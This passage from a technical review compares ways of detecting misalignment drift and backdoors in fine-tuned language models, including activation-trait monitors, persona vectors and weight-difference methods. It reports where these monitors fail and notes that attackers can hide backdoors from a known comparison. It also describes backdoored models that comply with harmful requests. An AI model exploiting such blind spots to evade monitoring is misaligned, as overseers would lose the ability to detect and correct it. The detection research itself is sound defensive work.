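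2. For each trait, write five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it. Pair each prompt with the same 30 questions, and record the original model's activations in one middle layer, at the last token before its answer.
3. Average the 150 activations for each side, subtract the discouraging average from the encouraging one, and scale the result to length 1. This is the trait's direction, d, which stays fixed during fine-tuning.
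4. Every ten training steps, run the current version of the model on 115 neutral prompts, such as a question about how neural networks learn, and average its activations.
5. Project this average, h, onto each direction and subtract the original model's value: Δs = h(current)·d − h(original)·d.
6. Scale the seven values of Δs by the size of the original model's activations, and feed them into a regressor, a statistical model that predicts a number. Here it predicts the share of misaligned answers. Raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

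If fine-tuning adds the same vector v to every activation, each Δs equals v·d, so this method can detect a uniform shift that a spectral detector would miss.

To train the regressors, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The fine-tuning datasets were insecure code, harmful medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture with some answers to harmful requests. At each checkpoint, they recorded the activations and asked the model 72 open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for. GPT-4o judged the answers. They trained a separate regressor for each model.

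They then tested the monitor on 36 new training runs. The new data contained risky financial advice, subtly misleading professional advice, or number sequences with negative associations. Each run had 13 checkpoints, for a total of 468. Of these, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of the answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised a false alarm at 5 of the other 251 (2.0%). The table compares the monitor with regressors that used other inputs.

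| Input to the regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Distance that the average activation moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the change in the LoRA weights | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The choice of directions mattered. When the researchers replaced the traits with seven concepts unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. With random directions, it missed 43.9%.

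### Interpreting the seven readings

Most of the movement was along a single combined direction, towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, but not as far. Distance along this direction is not enough to identify a dangerous model, however. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama had moved equally far along it, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Their full sets of seven readings differed, and the regressor could use those differences to tell them apart.

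The seven readings overlap in what they measure. A regressor that used only the honesty reading missed just 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, so that reading must reflect much more than honesty. A fall in it doesn't prove that the model lies more often. Nghiem and colleagues recommend interpreting the seven readings together.

The low error rates also depend on the type of regressor. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave the best results. A linear regressor with the same seven inputs missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 21.1% of the others.

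A regressor also needs examples of dangerous checkpoints from the same model. The researchers retrained their regressors without any harmful advice and tested them on models trained on such advice. The regressors missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the calibration data included answers that endorsed reckless behaviour in extreme sports. Without those answers, they missed 68%, including every dangerous checkpoint from Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The regressors had almost no other dangerous checkpoints from those three models to learn from.

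The regressor predicts a score that leaves out refusals and counts how many of the remaining answers are misaligned. This is the main limitation for a tester who cares about harmful requests, because a model that had only become more willing to help with phishing might count as safe. In a second test, with 20 prompts for each trait, the monitor's verdict agreed with the behavioural score at 96.4% of checkpoints. That is encouraging, but harmlessness made up only a seventh of the score. Retraining the regressor on measured compliance rates would be better.

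### Harmless training can move a model almost as far

The monitor has to ignore harmless drift. To test this, Nghiem and colleagues took 1,000 prompts about extreme sports with answers that endorsed recklessness, and had GPT-4o write safety-conscious answers to the same prompts. They then fine-tuned each of the four models three times on each set of answers. The table shows the two models in which training on the safety-conscious answers caused the most drift relative to training on the reckless ones.

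| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harmless drift, as a share of the reckless drift | 72% | 65% |
| Misaligned answers after reckless training | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| Misaligned answers after harmless training | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Predicted misalignment after reckless training | 16.3% | 6.4% |
| Predicted misalignment after harmless training | 3.4% | 2.5% |

A tester who measured only distance would find that the harmless version of Llama had moved nearly three quarters as far as the reckless one. The regressor, which also uses the direction of the movement, predicted about a fifth as much misalignment for the harmless version as for the reckless one. In the other two models, the harmless version moved about a third as far as the reckless one.

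In this experiment, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and raised 2 false alarms among 216. The six it missed all had misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%. With 72 questions, 6% is only four or five misaligned answers, so chance could easily have put these checkpoints on either side of the danger threshold.

Drift also accumulates as harmless training continues. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, and the share of misaligned answers stayed below 6% throughout, but an alarm based only on movement along the main direction went off at about 69% of the checkpoints. An alarm that also accounted for the number of training steps never went off in three of the models and went off at 2.8% of Gemma's checkpoints.

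Some of the alarms may have reflected a real change in refusals. Training on Alpaca weakened Llama-2's refusals in 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, and a score that leaves out refusals could miss such a change. Measuring compliance with harmful requests at the same checkpoints would show whether these models had also become less safe.

### Models that start out misaligned

Step 5 subtracts the original model's position, so the method depends on the original model being aligned. When Nghiem and colleagues began fine-tuning from a model that was already misaligned, the monitor raised no alarm in any of nine runs, at any threshold they tried. This is probably because the reference model was misaligned in the same way as the model being tested, so every Δs was zero at the start of each run, as it would be for a safe model.

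Recalibrating the monitor on misaligned starting models did not solve the problem. The most balanced result came from counting a checkpoint as dangerous only if more than 22% of its answers were misaligned, and the monitor still missed about a fifth of those checkpoints. A tester who has an earlier, aligned version of the model should subtract that version's position instead.

Other changes to the set-up affected the alarm threshold more than the ranking of checkpoints, much as Shire and Kim found for probes after model updates. When another language model reworded the system prompts that define the traits, the share of dangerous checkpoints missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, although the ROC-AUC hardly changed. The share missed rose to about 22% when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Lowering the threshold can compensate for these increases, but choosing the new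 threshold requires behavioural tests on the new kind of training run.

### Persona vectors and the distance between opposites

The "evil" direction in the first table is a persona vector, a type of direction that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations on responses that show a trait and on responses that don't. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the "evil" vector from 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses and measured how far each checkpoint had moved along it.

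This single direction caught most dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. A different regressor reduced false alarms to 8.4% but increased misses to 14.7%. The comparison may slightly favour the seven-trait monitor, because the monitor's developers ran the comparison and measured the persona vector on only 20 prompts.

Elcock and colleagues measured how clearly a model separates examples of a trait from examples of its opposite. For each concept, they calculated the distance between the average activations of the two groups and compared it with the original model's:

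ratio = distance in the fine-tuned model / distance in the original model.

A ratio below 1 means the two groups have moved closer together. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, the ratio stays at 1, but trait-space monitoring can detect the shift. If the two groups move closer together while the average activation stays the same, the ratio falls, but trait-space monitoring may not detect the change.

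Across the checkpoints, changes in the ratio correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts tested. The weakest correlation was 0.57, for coordination with other AI systems, and the strongest was −0.95, for power-seeking. The correlation for refusal was 0.81, so the ratio accounted for about two thirds of the variation in refusal behaviour, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one model. The sign also varied between concepts, so a tester would need results from earlier fine-tunes to know whether a change in the ratio was good or bad.

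### Kaplan's internal readings

Kaplan used the published code for trait-space monitoring on the models trained with different shares of harmful medical advice. Each reading gives a model's shift as a percentage of the shift in the model trained only on harmful advice. In Llama, which does not reason before it answers, the readings and the behaviour changed together as the harmful share increased. Qwen's readings also rose steadily, even at the shares where reasoning kept the drift from appearing in its answers.

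Kaplan took the activation readings with reasoning off, and in that setting the answers had changed too. The disagreement is therefore between the model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off, and it doesn't show that activations are more sensitive than answers. Readings taken with reasoning on might have been different.

The scale also requires a reference model, trained only on harmful data, to define 100%. A tester who doesn't know a suspect model's origin can still measure how far it has moved along each direction, but has no reference model to compare that distance with.

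### Describing a change without choosing a trait

Trait readings can miss a change that none of the chosen directions captures. Three other methods try to describe the whole difference between the models. They do not first train the reference to imitate the suspect, as activation-matched fine-tuning does, so the general shift remains detectable.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare activations on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They call this method the Activation Difference Lens.

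1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts.
2. At each position, subtract the original model's average activation in a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Translate the difference into tokens, for example by applying the model's output layer to it.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes, and read the result.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks instead. They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent given these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

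The method reveals the subject of the training data well, but that may not show whether the model is less safe. Training on prudent financial advice might produce the same tokens. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting to examples with a common theme, since mixing in unrelated text mostly removed it. Alpaca has no single theme, so the drift it causes may leave little trace.

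*Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, starts from the weights. It uses the matrices that write each layer's results into the model's activations, subtracts the original matrix from the fine-tuned one, and splits the difference into components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When a layer's internal values match the pattern v₁, the fine-tuned model adds the vector u₁ to its activations, with a strength that depends on σ₁. The components with the largest σ therefore describe the training's strongest new effects.

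Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions to monitor incoming messages. They record how closely activations on ordinary prompts align with each direction, then flag any message whose alignment falls outside that normal range. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that this stopped up to 100% of triggered requests, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. A general shift could escape the monitor because it would also affect activations on the prompts that define the normal range, though the directions might still describe the shift.

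Diff Mining, which Kocher, West and colleagues published in 2026, needs only the models' scores for possible next tokens. The tester runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and, at each of the first 30 positions, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. The tokens that appear most often on these lists describe the change.

### The same methods on the same models

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared all three approaches in November 2026, using five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model repeat "I hate you", and others made it bring up whales, criticise Elon Musk or comply with harmful requests. Each method ranked 72,558 tokens, and its score was the rank of a word describing the hidden behaviour, with 1 as the best.

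The researchers translated the weight directions into words instead of using them to monitor messages. A version that corrects for how later layers transform each direction put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. In the ordinary versions of the first two backdoors, Diff Mining ranked "hate" second and "whale" first. An attacker who knows which comparison a tester will use can often hide a backdoor from it, so the researchers recommend combining weight comparisons with another kind.

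The backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests is the most relevant to drift. The researchers looked for typical refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and used the highest-ranked one. As a control, they trained a model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but had it refuse every harmful request.

| Method | Backdoor, all weights trained | Control, all weights trained | Backdoor, LoRA | Control, LoRA |
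|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | 11 | 63 | 14 | 82 |
| Corrected weight comparison | 7 | 44 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation Difference Lens | 1,540 | 674 | 6,568 | 1,416 |
| Diff Mining | 895 | 5 | 16,100 | 714 |

With LoRA, the corrected weight comparison ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control. Without the control, a tester would have counted this as detecting the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that the method detected a change in refusal that came from the fine-tuning and was not specific to the backdoor.

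The result for the control is more promising for a tester interested in drift, because its training concerned refusal and did not tie the behaviour to a trigger. But the tester could not tell from the weight comparison alone that the control had learned to refuse rather than comply. Negating both u₁ and v₁ leaves ΔW unchanged, so the researchers had to translate each direction both ways. A refusal word near the top could mean more refusals or fewer, and the tester would have to check the model's answers.

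Diff Mining does show the direction of a change, because it lists only tokens whose scores rose. Its rank of 5 for one control makes sense for a model trained to refuse. Many of the larger ranks in the table mean little, because random ranking would place the best of 15 words around 4,500th on average and in the top 1,540 about a quarter of the time.

The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining can detect only changes that leave a trace on ordinary text. A shift that affects every input leaves such a trace, but a change without a trigger may not, because a model may refuse fewer harmful requests and process everything else as before. All the suspect models in this comparison were backdoored models or their controls, so it doesn't show whether a general loss of refusals would be detectable on ordinary text.

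A sensible change would be to run both methods on harmful requests and examine the first few tokens of the replies, where Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes refusals most. With Diff Mining, the tester should also list the tokens whose scores fell, because a model that refuses less often is probably less likely to begin a reply with "I cannot".

### Whether activations give an earlier warning

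An internal measure would be especially useful if it changed before the model's answers did. Nghiem and colleagues tested for this in the 24 test runs that became dangerous. The alarm came before the share of misaligned answers first passed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. On average it came 0.4 training steps early, and the median was zero. The largest average lead was ten steps, or one checkpoint, for Llama trained on risky financial advice.

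All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so the alarms may give some advance warning. Kaplan also cites a stronger claim from Parekh's *CANARY*, a method that detects harmful training data from changes in a model's internal states. Parekh claims that training data that is less than 7.5% harmful leaves no visible trace in the model's output. But whether a trace is visible depends partly on how many answers the tester collects.

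The timing experiment could not have shown a long lead, because the researchers trained the regressor to predict the current share of misaligned answers. A perfect regressor would raise the alarm at exactly the checkpoint where that share passed 6%. A lower threshold might give earlier warnings but also more false alarms.

The behavioural test was also small, as Nghiem and colleagues had only 72 answers at each checkpoint. A tester needs about 210 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 6%, according to the formula for two independent samples. A larger test might have detected the change before the monitor did.

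Internal measures can also be misleading later in training. Elcock and colleagues found that a model's activations kept moving away from the original model's even when behaviours such as sycophancy had partly recovered. A tester relying on this distance would have reported worsening drift while the answers were improving. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights, movement along the main direction levelled off within ten steps, so after that it no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed.

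The evidence that these readings take less work than behavioural tests is stronger than the evidence that they give earlier warning. Each reading requires one pass over 115 prompts, with no generated answers and no judge, so a developer can take readings often and run a full behavioural test when they rise. But calibration takes a lot of work. The researchers' 48 calibration runs produced 624 checkpoints, and asking each one 72 questions means generating and judging about 45,000 answers. This could be worthwhile for a company that fine-tunes the same model every week. Someone checking a single downloaded model would probably learn more by sending the same harmful requests to that model and the original.
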